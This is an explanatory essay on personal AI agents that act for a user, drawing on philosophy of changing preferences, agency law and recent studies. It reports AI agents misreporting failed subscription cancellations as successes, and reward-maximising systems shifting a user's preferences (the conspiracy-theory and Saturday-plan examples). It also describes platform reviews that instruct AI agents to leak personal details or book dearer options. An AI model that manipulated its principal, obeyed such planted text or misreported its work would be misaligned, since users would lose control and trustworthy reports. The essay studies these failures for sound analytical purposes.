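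On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favored the same patient. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier study from the same group by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, found a sharper contrast. In its larger experiment, people departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time on pairs that divided participants, and 1% or less on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. This inconsistency limits how well any agent can score, and it is concentrated in the hard cases, where Ana would most want the agent to be right.

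Keswani and colleagues then looked for changes in how people decided. For each session, they fitted a statistical model to each participant's 60 answers to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. They ran each participant's models from different sessions on 10,000 new pairs and measured how often the predictions matched, after correcting for chance. If someone's answers vary but her models' predictions match, she is probably weighing the same things each time and wavering on close calls. If the predictions differ, she may have started to decide differently.

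The researchers divided participants at the midpoint of each measure, which gave four groups:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | Apparent way of deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | relied increasingly on the features they cared about most |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | did the same, but began with more features |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | used many features in much the same way each time |
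| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | used many features and changed their weights between sessions |

The group sizes do not show how many people changed, because a split at the midpoint always puts half the participants on the less stable side. The last row may also include people who answered carelessly but never changed their minds, because a model fitted to 60 answers picks up any noise in them. People in that row did answer faster than those in the row above.

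Instability made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained separate models on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the last group than in the first. The gap was 5 points when they trained a single language model on everyone's answers. In three of the four tests, errors for the last group also grew the further a question came after the training data. This growth is better evidence of drift than the high error rate, because pure noise would make predictions about equally bad throughout. But the experiment lasted only two weeks, and the errors may have grown because participants became bored.

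The researchers admit that choices alone don't reveal why someone changed. A participant who considers fewer features with each session may be getting tired, or she may have worked out what matters to her. An agent should ignore the change if she is just tired, but otherwise follow it. The researchers therefore recommend asking people for their reasons.

A builder could estimate how much of Ana's inconsistency is noise by having the agent repeat questions. Suppose she contradicts herself on 10% of the questions it repeats the same afternoon and 25% of those it repeats six months later. Her values are unlikely to change within an afternoon, so 10% is a fair estimate of the noise, and something else must explain most of the other 15 percentage points.

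Ana may act differently without her values having changed. If Marko finds a job and starts paying his own rent, she may stop guarding the 130,000 euros while caring about him just as much. If she learns that her share fund recovered from both earlier falls, she may hold it through the next one because she is better informed. Her values may also have changed, for example if she has grown less attached to her brother. In the first two cases, the agent should update its facts and leave its model of her values alone. If it instead concluded that she no longer cared about Marko, it could still be making bad decisions long after he was out of work again.

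### Margo

The best-known case in the debate over real changes in a person is Margo, a woman with advanced dementia. *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) recounts that a medical student described her as "one of the happiest people I have known". The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while well, had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia. She now catches pneumonia, which is easy to cure but will kill her if untreated. According to *Dementia, identity and the role of friends* (Cowley, 2018), Dworkin thought that doctors should honor the refusal and let her die.

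In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) had proposed that we respect people's choices because autonomy lets each person shape her life as a whole by her own values. He rejected the explanation that people usually know what is good for them, because we also let people smoke when they themselves think they shouldn't. In his view, someone with severe dementia can no longer shape her life this way, so her present wishes can't cancel the plans she made when she could.

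Dworkin tested this on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a statement refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If the man is in his right mind when he begs, doctors should give him blood, because he has changed his mind while still in charge of his life. But suppose he begs while deranged by an accident, and everyone is confident that, if given blood, he would recover and be appalled that he had received it. Dworkin thought giving him blood would violate his autonomy. He accepted that his view has "austere consequences", since respect for autonomy can then require doctors to refuse treatment to a patient who pleads to live, but he allowed that they might have other good reasons to provide it.

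Dworkin also argued that honoring the refusal could be good for Margo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains his distinction between experiential interests, such as enjoying music, and critical interests, which are met when what one values comes about. A sailor may care that his wooden boat survives, and someone can preserve it for his sake even after he dies. Dworkin thought others could likewise protect Margo from a life she had considered degrading, though she no longer understood why she had minded.

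The law professor Rebecca Dresser disagreed. She argued that a decision made today can affect only a patient's present and future, so it is pointless to serve interests the patient no longer has. She also suggested that severe dementia may leave so little of someone's psychology intact that the earlier person no longer exists, and so has no authority over the later one. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995), she concluded that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. In slides for a talk, *Advance Care Planning*, she added that people are poor at predicting what life with dementia would be like.

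In her reply to Dworkin, *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Agnieszka Jaworska accepts more of his framework but disputes his claims that patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests and have lost the capacity for autonomy. She separates the ability to value something from the ability to act on that value in a complicated world. A patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still care deeply about her family but be too confused to act on it. Jaworska thinks the surrogate should then follow the patient's present values and help her carry them out.

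Margo may be too ill for this argument to protect her. But in her encyclopedia entry, Jaworska argues that even a patient who can no longer value anything has a strong interest in staying alive. She thinks this interest can outweigh the earlier person's wish for a life story that ends well.

### Ana at 74

The positions are easier to compare in a case where Ana's wishes change but her life is not at stake. Suppose that at 58 she writes: "If I get dementia, go on paying Marko's rent from my savings, even if I ask for the money." At 74, she has dementia and has forgotten the arrangement. She loves going out in the afternoons with a paid companion and asks to go every day. The companion and the rent each cost 600 euros a month, and Ana can afford only one.

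Dworkin's view supports paying the rent, provided Ana has lost the general capacity to run her life by her own values. She made the decision with this situation in mind and never reversed it while she was competent. Marko's security is also one of her critical interests, and the payments serve it whether or not she remembers them.

Dresser's view favors the companion, because Ana can enjoy the outings and gets nothing from the rent. That view seems less convincing here than in Margo's case, because Ana never wanted the rent in order to feel good, and Marko still needs somewhere to live. If serving past wishes were always pointless, nobody would have reason to carry out a will for the sake of the person who made it.

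On Jaworska's view, someone has to spend time with Ana. If she brightens at Marko's name and worries about whether he has eaten, she still values his welfare, though she no longer understands what rent is. Her surrogate should pay the rent because of what she values now. If she has stopped caring about Marko and the companion has become important to her, the money should go to the companion.

An agent that had known Ana for sixteen years could easily get this wrong. It would have thousands of messages about Marko and very few about the companion, who arrived after Ana stopped writing emails. Its prediction would mostly describe the earlier Ana, even if the builder intended it to follow her present values.

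Dworkin's view also gives value cloning less support than it might seem to. He insisted that respecting a past decision requires evidence that the patient actually made a decision about her present circumstances. An inference from her habits and character is not enough, because then other people would be constructing her life for her. So a model's prediction that Ana would have wanted the rent paid would not have the authority of her written instruction.

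Some philosophers think even a written instruction lacks this authority. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that respecting people's autonomy means honoring only the desires they still have. On that view, once Ana no longer held a wish, her explicit instruction to follow it would have about as much authority as a model's guess at it.

### When the person is still competent

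Ana may also change while she is well. The philosopher Derek Parfit considered someone who, when young, wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. Later in life, he no longer wants to write poems. It is hard to believe that his old desire gives him any reason to write them.

Suppose Ana decides at 65 that paying the rent has discouraged Marko from looking for work, and she wants to stop. She has considered her old reason and rejected it, so the old wish has no more claim on her than the poet's ambition has on him. An agent that kept quoting the earlier instruction would be a nuisance. At 74, she has forgotten the arrangement without rejecting the reason for it, so it is more plausible that the old wish still counts. The agent's records might look the same in both cases, with fewer and fewer messages about the rent. To tell the cases apart, the agent needs to keep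 Ana's reasons along with her instructions.

L. A. Paul, another philosopher, calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone something she could not have learned any other way and also changes what she cares about most. Her best-known example is having a first child. Suppose Ana, at 60, is wondering whether to have Marko move in with her. She can't know what that would be like, and living with him might change her priorities, so her present preferences are a poor guide. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become in it.

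A digital twin could predict whether Ana would be glad afterwards, but she might be glad either way, because the choice could change her. If Marko moved in, she might become someone who was glad of the company, and if he didn't, she might come to value her independence and be glad she had said no. Accurate predictions of both outcomes would not settle what she should do. The agent could still find out how often brothers and sisters who live together fall out, but it should leave the decision to Ana.

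Paul's argument also weakens the authority of the instruction Ana wrote at 58, because she had never lived with dementia and could not know how much the outings would mean to her. But it provides nothing to replace the instruction, since nobody chooses dementia to discover what it is like.

Richard Pettigrew proposes that someone whose preferences change should weigh those of her past, present and future selves together. Suppose the earlier Ana would rate paying the rent 10 out of 10 and hiring the companion 2, while Ana at 74 would rate the rent 1 and the companion 8. If both count equally, the rent scores higher, 5.5 to 5. The companion scores higher if the earlier Ana gets less than about 47% of the weight. At 40%, for example, it leads 5.6 to 4.6.

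This approach has the advantage of counting every self, but somebody has to choose the weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the view of the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who holds that a person's concern for her past and future selves should weaken as the psychological connections between them weaken. That suggests giving little weight to an earlier self whom the present Ana barely resembles. But when a once-rational person has become very severely demented, McMahan would put the earlier self's interests first, partly because they belong to the longer and more substantial part of the life.

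The ratings also need a common scale. A 10 from one Ana may express no stronger a feeling than an 8 from the other, and nobody can ask the two to compare their scores. If an agent reported "5.5 to 5" to her attorney, the attorney wouldn't see that the figures depend on two guesses.

### How an agent can cause the change it obeys

So far, Ana has changed through illness, experience or reflection. An agent that manages her mail, money and Saturday plans for years may also change what she wants, then treat the new preference as her own. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a formal model of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

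In the standard model of a learning system, the system observes a state of the world, s, takes an action, a, and receives a reward that depends on what happens. The rule that assigns rewards never changes. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for everything about the person that affects how she judges outcomes, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes R_θ, so the same event can get a different score from a different version of the person. The model's central formula gives the probability of what comes next:

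T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

Here s′ is the next state of the world and θ′ is the next version of the person. Both can depend on the system's action a, so that action can affect how the person later judges what the system does.

In one example, Bob's AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, but if he came to believe them, he would want to see more. The first time the system shows him one, he gives it a reward of −100. By the second time, he believes them and gives it 100. After three rounds the system's total is 100, more than it would have earned by leaving him alone. A system that maximizes its total reward, with each round scored by what Bob wants at the time, will therefore convert him if it has at least three rounds. It will do so even without any intent to deceive him.

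A personal agent could do something similar without dramatic persuasion. If it declines most of Ana's Saturday invitations, her friends may stop inviting her, and she may get used to staying at home. Her later behavior would then confirm the agent's view that she dislikes going out. The agent's questions can also affect her preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak to begin with. So an agent that asks Ana to choose between two care homes may strengthen a very slight preference.

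### Which plan each objective selects

A worked example shows how much depends on which version of Ana the agent tries to satisfy. Suppose it has to choose one plan for her Saturdays and keep to it for two years. If it does nothing, she will go on visiting Marko as usual. Under plan A, it finds outings that she and Marko can enjoy together. Under plan B, it keeps accepting invitations for her and cutting the visits short. The early Ana dislikes this, but after a year she has new friends and a taste for parties, and she has become the later Ana. Only plan B changes her. The two versions would rate each year of each plan as follows:

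| | Early Ana | Later Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 5 | 5 |
| Plan A | 6 | 6 |
| Plan B | 3 | 10 |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system. Their totals over the two years are:

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Inaction | Plan A | Plan B | Selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | the early Ana's, for both years | 10 | 12 | 6 | A |
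| Real-time reward | those of whichever Ana is living each year | 10 | 12 | 13 | B |
| Final reward | those of Ana as she is at the end, for both years | 10 | 12 | 20 | B |
| Natural shifts reward | those of Ana as she would have been without the agent | 10 | 12 | 6 | A |
| Constrained real-time reward | as for real-time reward, but only for plans that don't change her | 10 | 12 | ruled out | A |
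| Myopic reward | the present Ana's, for the current year only | 5 | 6 | 3 | A |
| Privileged reward | those of the Ana the designer considers correct | 10 | 12 | 6 or 20 | A or B |
| ParetoUD | every Ana's, each compared with inaction | allowed | allowed | ruled out | A |

Real-time reward selects B, though it may look like the fairest of these methods because each Ana judges the year she lives through. B's lead also grows with time. Over ten years, A would score 60 and B would score 93, because B gives the early Ana one bad year and the later Ana nine excellent ones. Weighing the two selves as Pettigrew proposes would also select B, unless the early Ana got more than four-sevenths of the weight.

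Final reward favors B even more strongly, because the early Ana's opinion doesn't count at all once the agent has changed her. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this objective, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced their judgment. They suggest this could help explain why chatbots flatter people.

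Initial reward selects A here, but it can fail badly in other cases. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's poet into Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximized his initial reward would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. The same objective can keep people in their old views. If a therapy chatbot learned what a user wanted while he still endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, it might go on encouraging those patterns when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

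Looking only a short way ahead doesn't always work either. It selects A in this example because B starts badly, but some kinds of influence are pleasant at first and harmful later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a reader's attention but then makes her trust the site less.

### A rule that no self may lose

The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A plan meets this condition if every version of the person that the agent could bring about would rate it at least as highly as inaction. In symbols, for every such θ,

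EU_θ(plan) ≥ EU_θ(inaction),

where EU_θ is the total reward that version θ would expect from the whole plan. Among the plans that pass, the agent then chooses one that no other passing plan could improve on for one version without making it worse for another.

Plan B fails because the early Ana scores it 6 over two years, below the 10 she gives inaction. The later Ana would gain 10 points from B, but the rule doesn't let one self's gains offset another's losses. Plan A passes because both versions score it 12 and inaction 10. Inaction also passes, since it is no worse than itself, but both versions prefer A, so the agent selects A.

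The rule also needs no common scale, because it compares each Ana's ratings only with that same Ana's other ratings. Real-time reward depends heavily on a common scale. If the later Ana is no more satisfied at 10 than the early Ana would be at 8, B's total falls from 13 to 11, and real-time reward also selects A.

But the rule can also forbid good changes. Suppose Ana dreads speaking in public, and under plan C the agent would keep nudging her to practice. The early Ana rates this plan 4, and the later Ana, who has come to enjoy public speaking, rates it 10. The rule excludes C for the same reason it excludes B, though many people would be grateful for the help. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that the influence on Bob can look desirable when a different story is attached to the same numbers, so the mathematics alone can't determine which changes are acceptable. In some of their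 examples, the rule allows the agent only to do nothing.

If the principal is still well, the agent can partly solve this problem by asking her in advance. If Ana says at 58 that she wants to become less afraid of speaking, her rating of plan C may rise above 5, and the rule then permits it. She is unlikely to say the same of plan B if the agent describes it honestly. Asking in advance works only if the agent can foresee the change well enough to describe it, and can ask without steering her into consenting.

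A builder would also have to define inaction, which Carroll and colleagues admit can be difficult. After an agent has screened Ana's invitations for three years, doing nothing could mean passing them all on to her, leaving them unanswered or continuing to screen them. Each would affect her Saturdays differently. The least arbitrary comparison is probably with how she lived before she had the agent, though she would have changed somewhat in three years even without it.

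Training the agent on how satisfied Ana says she was with her Saturday, asked every Sunday, would be close to using real-time reward, though many builders will be tempted to do this and skip all of the above. Under plan B, her scores would be poor in the first year and excellent from then on, and the builder might take the improvement as proof that the agent had got to know her. To notice that her wants had changed, somebody would need a dated record of what she wanted before the agent started, with her reasons. They would then have to show it to her and ask whether she was happy with the change. Her answer would come from the later Ana, so it could not show that the early Ana would have agreed.

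## When the agent should act, ask or decline

Asking Ana is usually the surest way to find out what she wants, but each question takes some of her time. A sensible agent would ask when a wrong guess is likely to be worse for her than being asked. This rule assumes that the agent has permission to act, which it does not gain by guessing accurately what Ana wants.

### The cost of a mistake and the cost of a question

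Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess matches what Ana would say, L the loss to her if the guess is wrong, and c the cost of asking her. Acting on the guess costs her (1 − p) × L on average, and asking costs her c. The agent should therefore act without asking only if

(1 − p) × L < c, which is the same as L < c / (1 − p).

Suppose a question costs Ana 2 euros, or five minutes of her time at 24 euros an hour. The rule then limits what the agent may risk:

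| Expected agreement with Ana | Largest mistake the agent may risk alone |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5 euros |
| 73% | about 7.40 euros |
| 90% | 20 euros |
| 95% | 40 euros |
| 99% | 200 euros |

The Stanford twins built from interviews and surveys matched about 73% of people's survey answers. An agent that was right no more often about Ana's mail could decide very little on its own. If it was right 95% of the time, it could answer many routine messages. If wrongly selling her share fund would cost her 3,000 euros, the agent would have to be more than 99.9% sure to sell without asking.

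An agent can also make a mistake by doing nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that he wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked him, or drafted the appointment, depending on the expected benefits and harms of each.

The same calculation applies to the farewell dinner. Suppose accepting is worth 10 euros to Ana if she wants to go and costs her 30 euros' worth of trouble if she doesn't, while leaving the invitation unanswered is worth nothing either way. If the chance that she wants to go is below 20%, asking costs more than it gains on average, so the agent should leave the invitation unanswered. It should ask if the chance is between 20% and about 93%, and accept if it is higher.

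How disruptive a question is also depends on when the agent asks it. Horvitz wanted systems to consider waiting until an interruption would be less distracting. Five questions together at breakfast would probably disrupt Ana less than one during a council meeting.

### Choosing what to ask

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same idea when there are many possible actions and questions. The value of a question is

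(expected value of the best action after the answer) − (expected value of the best action now),

and the agent asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds the cost of asking. With two options and a reliable answer, the value comes to (1 − p) × L, which gives the simple rule again. The general version also rules out pointless questions. If Ana will go to the dinner only if Marko is away, asking whether she likes the colleague is worth nothing, because neither answer would change the reply.

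Many systems instead ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level. That ignores the stakes. An agent that is 90% sure should perhaps go ahead with a parking permit but ask about a share sale. Dong and colleagues compared the two methods on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But they set the penalty for asking a question themselves, and the method depends on the accuracy of the language model's estimates of its own probabilities.

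It also undervalues answers that the agent can reuse, because it looks only one question ahead. Suppose a walking club invites Ana out 12 times a year, and guessing her reply costs her an average of 50 cents each time. If asking her costs 2 euros, it isn't worthwhile for any single invitation. But one answer that settled all 12 would save her 6 euros.

### What the calculation leaves out

The agent may be wrong about how often it is right. If it reports 95% confidence but is right only 85% of the time, it will risk mistakes of up to 40 euros when the limit should be about 13. Its average accuracy can also mislead, because people contradict themselves most on close decisions. An agent that is right about 95% of Ana's mail may be right about far fewer of the messages she would find difficult. If it asks only when it is unsure, it will seldom learn about its confident mistakes, so it should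 sometimes ask even when it is confident.

Irreversible acts need more caution than the formula implies. It treats a 1% chance of losing 200 euros like a certain loss of 2 euros, which is reasonable for small losses that average out over a year, but much less so for a loss Ana could never recover. Wu and colleagues want agents to verify irreversible actions before taking them and to save checkpoints they can return to, with safeguards that hold even when the model's judgment is wrong. An agent that is unsure can also often do something more limited than the full task. Horvitz's program showed the user a whole week of his calendar when it could not tell which day a message meant. Similarly, Ana's agent could tell the host that she will confirm by Thursday.

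L also measures only the loss to Ana, though some mistakes harm other people. If the agent is nearly certain that she would reject a carer because of their foreign surname, it would send the rejection under the formula. Asking her wouldn't help, because she might confirm it. The agent should decline and tell her why.

Finally, Ana may want to make some decisions herself even if the agent would get them right. One can add a term, a, for what it costs her to be left out:

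(1 − p) × L + a < c.

If she would give up 5 euros' worth of time to answer old friends herself, then a is 5 and c is 2, and the agent should not answer for her, however accurate it is. In practice, she would find it easier to list the decisions that the agent must always bring to her.

### Where authority comes from

Agency law covers people who act for others, such as brokers and lawyers. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), the standard American statement of that law, defines agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control.

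The agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, in line with what the principal has conveyed to it, that she wants it to act. Accurately predicting what she would do meets only part of this definition. If Ana has never let the agent trade, it may reasonably believe that she would sell, but she has not conveyed that it may sell for her.

Consent can be implicit. Trans-Lex, a collection of principles of international commercial law, states that a principal's conduct can imply authority. If the agent pays Marko's rent every month, reports each payment, and Ana never objects, her conduct may imply permission for the next payment, but probably not for selling her shares.

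A prediction that Ana would approve cannot give the agent permission, but predictions still matter once she has given it. If she tells the agent to handle her Saturday invitations as she would, a good prediction helps it work out what she has authorized. Predictions also matter because, under the Restatement, an agent's actual authority ends when circumstances should lead it to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If Marko finds a well-paid job, the agent should check with Ana before it pays his rent again, even though she has not withdrawn her instruction.

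The agent's authority also ends once it knows that Ana has permanently lost capacity, unless a written document, such as a lasting power of attorney, preserves that authority. Some acts cannot be delegated. For example, if the law requires Ana to vote in person, a vote cast by her agent does not count as hers.

Apparent authority protects the people an agent deals with. It exists when they reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal because of something the principal said or did. Suppose Ana tells the bank that her agent handles her account, but privately tells the agent to sell no more than 20,000 euros of shares. If the agent sells all 70,000 euros' worth, the bank may be able to hold her to the sale. Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority, so if Ana dismisses the agent, she should tell the bank.

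Ana could also approve an unauthorized act afterwards, which is called ratification. DeMott writes in *Ratification* that ratification binds the principal as if the agent had had actual authority when it acted. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a case that shows a limit on ratification. A marketing firm had sent an unlawful text message, and the court held that five other companies could not have ratified it because the firm was not acting as their agent.

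If an agent makes a sale for Ana without her permission, it has acted without authority until she ratifies the sale, even if it correctly predicted a 95% chance that she would. The choice to ratify belongs to her, and she would make it knowing how the sale turned out.

An agent with authority still owes its principal loyalty. It has to act for her benefit, obey her lawful instructions, and take no material benefit from third parties for what it does on her behalf. She can consent to an exception, but only after the agent tells her the material facts, and only for a specific act or a type of act that she could reasonably expect. If a hotel pays a commission whenever the agent books Ana a room, a line in the terms of service may not count as her consent.

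This law concerns people and organizations. In a textbook on agency law, Kleinberger (2011) writes that a computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. On that view, Ana's software has no legal duty to be loyal to her, and she would have to rely on whatever duties its maker has. Builders can still use the rules. If an agent records what Ana permitted, when and in what words, it can check whether she authorized an action separately from guessing whether she wants it.

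### Four gaps

Other people may not know whether Ana or her agent made a decision. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical designer, Maya, whose AI twin answers messages and attends minor meetings for her. The twin learns from her emails and past decisions, and her colleagues come to treat it as Maya. But it agrees to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have stated directly.

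Bonagiri and colleagues describe four gaps that such a twin creates. If Ana's agent declines the farewell dinner, they might look like this:

- **Source gap:** her old colleague can't tell whether Ana wrote the refusal, approved it or never saw it.
- **Authorization gap:** Ana told the agent to handle invitations, but would not have wanted it to refuse this one.
- **Interpretation gap:** the colleague finds the message cold and concludes that Ana has gone off him.
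- **Liability gap:** if he complains, Ana, the company that provides the agent and whoever deployed it can each blame the others.

A label such as "sent by Ana's agent" closes the source gap. Narrower permissions reduce the authorization gap. A log of the agent's actions and the permission for each would help settle who was responsible. The interpretation gap is harder to close, since the colleague may still take the refusal as a sign of what Ana feels. Greater fidelity can widen this gap, because people are more likely to read a message in her style as her considered view.

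### Whether a twin should ever commit its principal

*From Role to Person* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) argues that an agent representing a colleague may share what that person knows and thinks, but should never impersonate them or commit to anything on their behalf. The paper's main concern is what happens when someone doubts the agent. Suppose Ana's agent tells a coworker that she opposes a new parking scheme, and he is surprised. He can't tell from the message whether the agent has a poor model of Ana, the language model made something up, or he knows her views less well than he thought.

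People learn when to trust a system by seeing where it goes wrong. Andersson and Elmqvist think coworkers can't do this with an agent that stands in for someone, because they have no independent access to the real person's views. That is too strong if Ana is back at her desk on Monday, since the coworker can ask her. It fits better when the principal is rarely available or coworkers are too embarrassed to raise doubts. The argument comes from discussions during the design of a system, and they have not yet tested it on users.

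Bonagiri and colleagues consider delegation common and often valuable, so they reject a ban on it and propose limited permissions that the person can inspect and revoke. Wu and colleagues go further and want agents to take over routine decisions in areas the user has delegated. They argue that otherwise people save the effort of doing tasks but still have to supervise them.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) experiment, its Claude model interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then bargained for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 binding deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Most participants said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

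The market's low prices favored agents that act without asking. The median price across all versions of the market was $12. At that price, if a bad purchase wastes the whole amount and a question costs $2, an agent needs to be right only about 83% of the time to justify buying without asking.

But people's satisfaction with an agent is weak evidence that it represented them well. In two parallel versions of the market, a weaker model bargained for some people. The stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Yet people rated the deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 who had tried both models in those versions preferred the weaker model's results. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic notes that the experiment does not reflect how it thinks agents should be deployed.

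The ban on impersonation is more convincing than the ban on commitments. An agent can accept a booking under its own label, and a wrong booking shows up in Ana's calendar, where she can correct it. A message that passes for hers deceives the recipient even when it is accurate. For Ana, a reasonable division might be:

| Decision | The agent should | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Renew a parking permit | act | Ana has delegated it, and a mistake is cheap |
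| Answer the dinner invitation | ask, or hold the reply | it doesn't know whether Marko will be away |
| Sell the share fund | ask | a mistake is expensive, and she may want to decide |
| Reject a carer for a foreign surname | decline | it harms someone else, and her approval would not change that |
| Refuse a ventilator after her stroke | decline, and show her attorney the evidence | it has no authority and cannot ask her |

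### Speaking for someone in a group

An agent may also represent Ana where a group makes the decision, for example if her residents' association is drafting a statement about parking. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that it need not copy what she would say. A good representative leads to the same collective outcome she would have reached herself, or strictly, to outcomes with the same expected value. In simplified form, they measure how far it falls short as

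the maximum over τ and Q of | E[Q(outcome with the person)] − E[Q(outcome with the agent)] |,

where τ is the procedure the group uses and Q is a way of valuing outcomes.

Testing whether the agent matches Ana's words would be too strict when her phrasing doesn't affect the statement, and too lenient when a small error in her first comment changes the draft and everything after it. Comparing outcomes deals with both problems. But if the association votes 150 to 50, an agent that votes the wrong way for Ana still passes, because the outcome is the same. The definition therefore takes the worst result over many procedures, and a builder should include close votes among them.

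Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea with data from 2,290 people in the UK. In groups of three to five, these people had written opinions on political questions and then criticized a consensus statement drafted by an AI mediator, which revised it in response. The researchers trained models to write such criticisms in people's place, and tested them on people whose data had not been used in training. Revised statements based on the models' criticisms scored about as well as those based on the people's own, while criticisms from untrained models led to clearly lower scores.

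The scores were another model's predictions of how far each person would agree, not ratings from the people themselves. In a separate automated comparison, the models differed little when they replaced only one person. Jarrett and colleagues think this was because the mediator tended to ignore unusual criticisms. An agent could therefore look like a good representative of someone whose criticisms the mediator would have ignored anyway. Jarrett and colleagues intend their representatives for simulating decisions and do not propose them as substitutes for human accountability.

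Habermolt is a public website where agents represent their users in actual discussions. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how each agent interviews its user and keeps notes, then joins discussions on its own schedule, whenever it judges that it knows enough about the user's views. The agent writes an opinion, may propose a group statement, and ranks the statements that all the agents have proposed. The site combines the rankings to choose a winning statement, and users can correct anything their agent has written.

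Agents acting alone gave more similar opinions than agents that had just interviewed their users about the topic. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the highest score, opinions in the same discussion averaged 0.745 when agents acted alone and 0.649 after a topic interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions from agents acting alone began with the same phrase. Longer notes about the user didn't make opinions more distinctive. The agents may have been filling gaps with the language model's usual views. If so, their judgment that they knew enough was a poor guide to when to speak. But only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and Low and colleagues did not compare the opinions with what users would have written.

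Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only eight had ever revised one, although the site emailed users every week with an action to review. A builder can't assume the other 83 were satisfied, since many may never have looked. A correction changes what the agent writes in future, but not what it already wrote in similar discussions. The site also doesn't distinguish between an agent's mistake and a user's change of mind. A separate button for each would be a simple improvement.

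### Agents under pressure

A website's owner may want something different from what Ana wants. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested whether agents follow their user's instructions while booking and buying on a simulated platform. To succeed, an agent had to choose the right option, stay within its authority, share only the personal details the service needed, and report truthfully. It also had to ask before sharing two details the user had named, and before spending above a set limit.

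Liu tested 17 open-weight language models, whose success rates ranged from 2% to 82%. A simple rule-based program succeeded every time and asked no unnecessary questions. Another program, which asked before every step, also always succeeded but asked 2.12 unnecessary questions per task. The more successful language models generally asked fewer unnecessary questions, partly because the weakest ones kept repeating themselves. Asking more often therefore doesn't show that an agent is careful.

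The most common breach was a failure to ask for consent. Even without added pressure, agents did not ask before sending a detail the user wanted to be consulted about in 22% of tasks. In 97.9% of all such breaches, the service needed the detail and the simulated user would have agreed to share it. These were still breaches because the user had told the agents to ask.

Liu ran each task with and without particular kinds of pressure:

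| Pressure from the platform | Failure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two extra "recommended" fields on a form | sends a detail the service doesn't need | 2.4% | 58% |
| A review telling AI agents to include personal details | sends at least one of them | 0.7% | 41% |
| A review telling AI agents to book a dearer option | books it | 12% | 33% |
| An extra already ticked | buys an extra the user didn't want | 0% | 11.3% |
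| A countdown and scarcity warning | books the dearer option | 11% | 14% |
| A "sponsored" label | books the dearer option | 11% | 12% |

The last two pressures may have done little because the user had told the agent to take the cheapest suitable option. Clear instructions also mattered when agents tried to cancel subscriptions. When the user had ruled out special offers in advance, no agent accepted an offer or a pause in 1,343 attempts. Without that instruction, agents accepted one 168 times, though four models accounted for all of these. In 184 of the 440 cases where agents met obstacles and failed to cancel, they told the user they had succeeded.

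Giving two of the models a checklist of the test's requirements raised their success rates by nine and five percentage points. Hiding advertising, reviews and optional fields from them helped about as much or less, and didn't help with missing consent. A builder would probably do better to enforce consent outside the model, so that a form can't receive Ana's date of birth until she agrees to share it.

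The results may not apply to the strongest commercial agents, which Liu did not test. Most of the models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. The simulated user always answered correctly and never got tired of questions, which makes asking look more reliable than it would be with Ana.

### Weighing value against supervision

Liu reports success and unnecessary questions separately, because users should decide how many interruptions it is worth to prevent a leak. The Agentic Oversight Index, the score U − λP that Wu and colleagues propose, combines an agent's value with the burden of supervising it. They calculate the value as

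U = tanh((V − C) / s),

where V is what the agent's work is worth to the user, C is its running cost, and s is a scale chosen for the type of task. The function tanh keeps U between −1 and 1. In one version of the index, the burden P counts how often the user has to step in, how long she spends, how hard her decisions are and how much checking she has to do.

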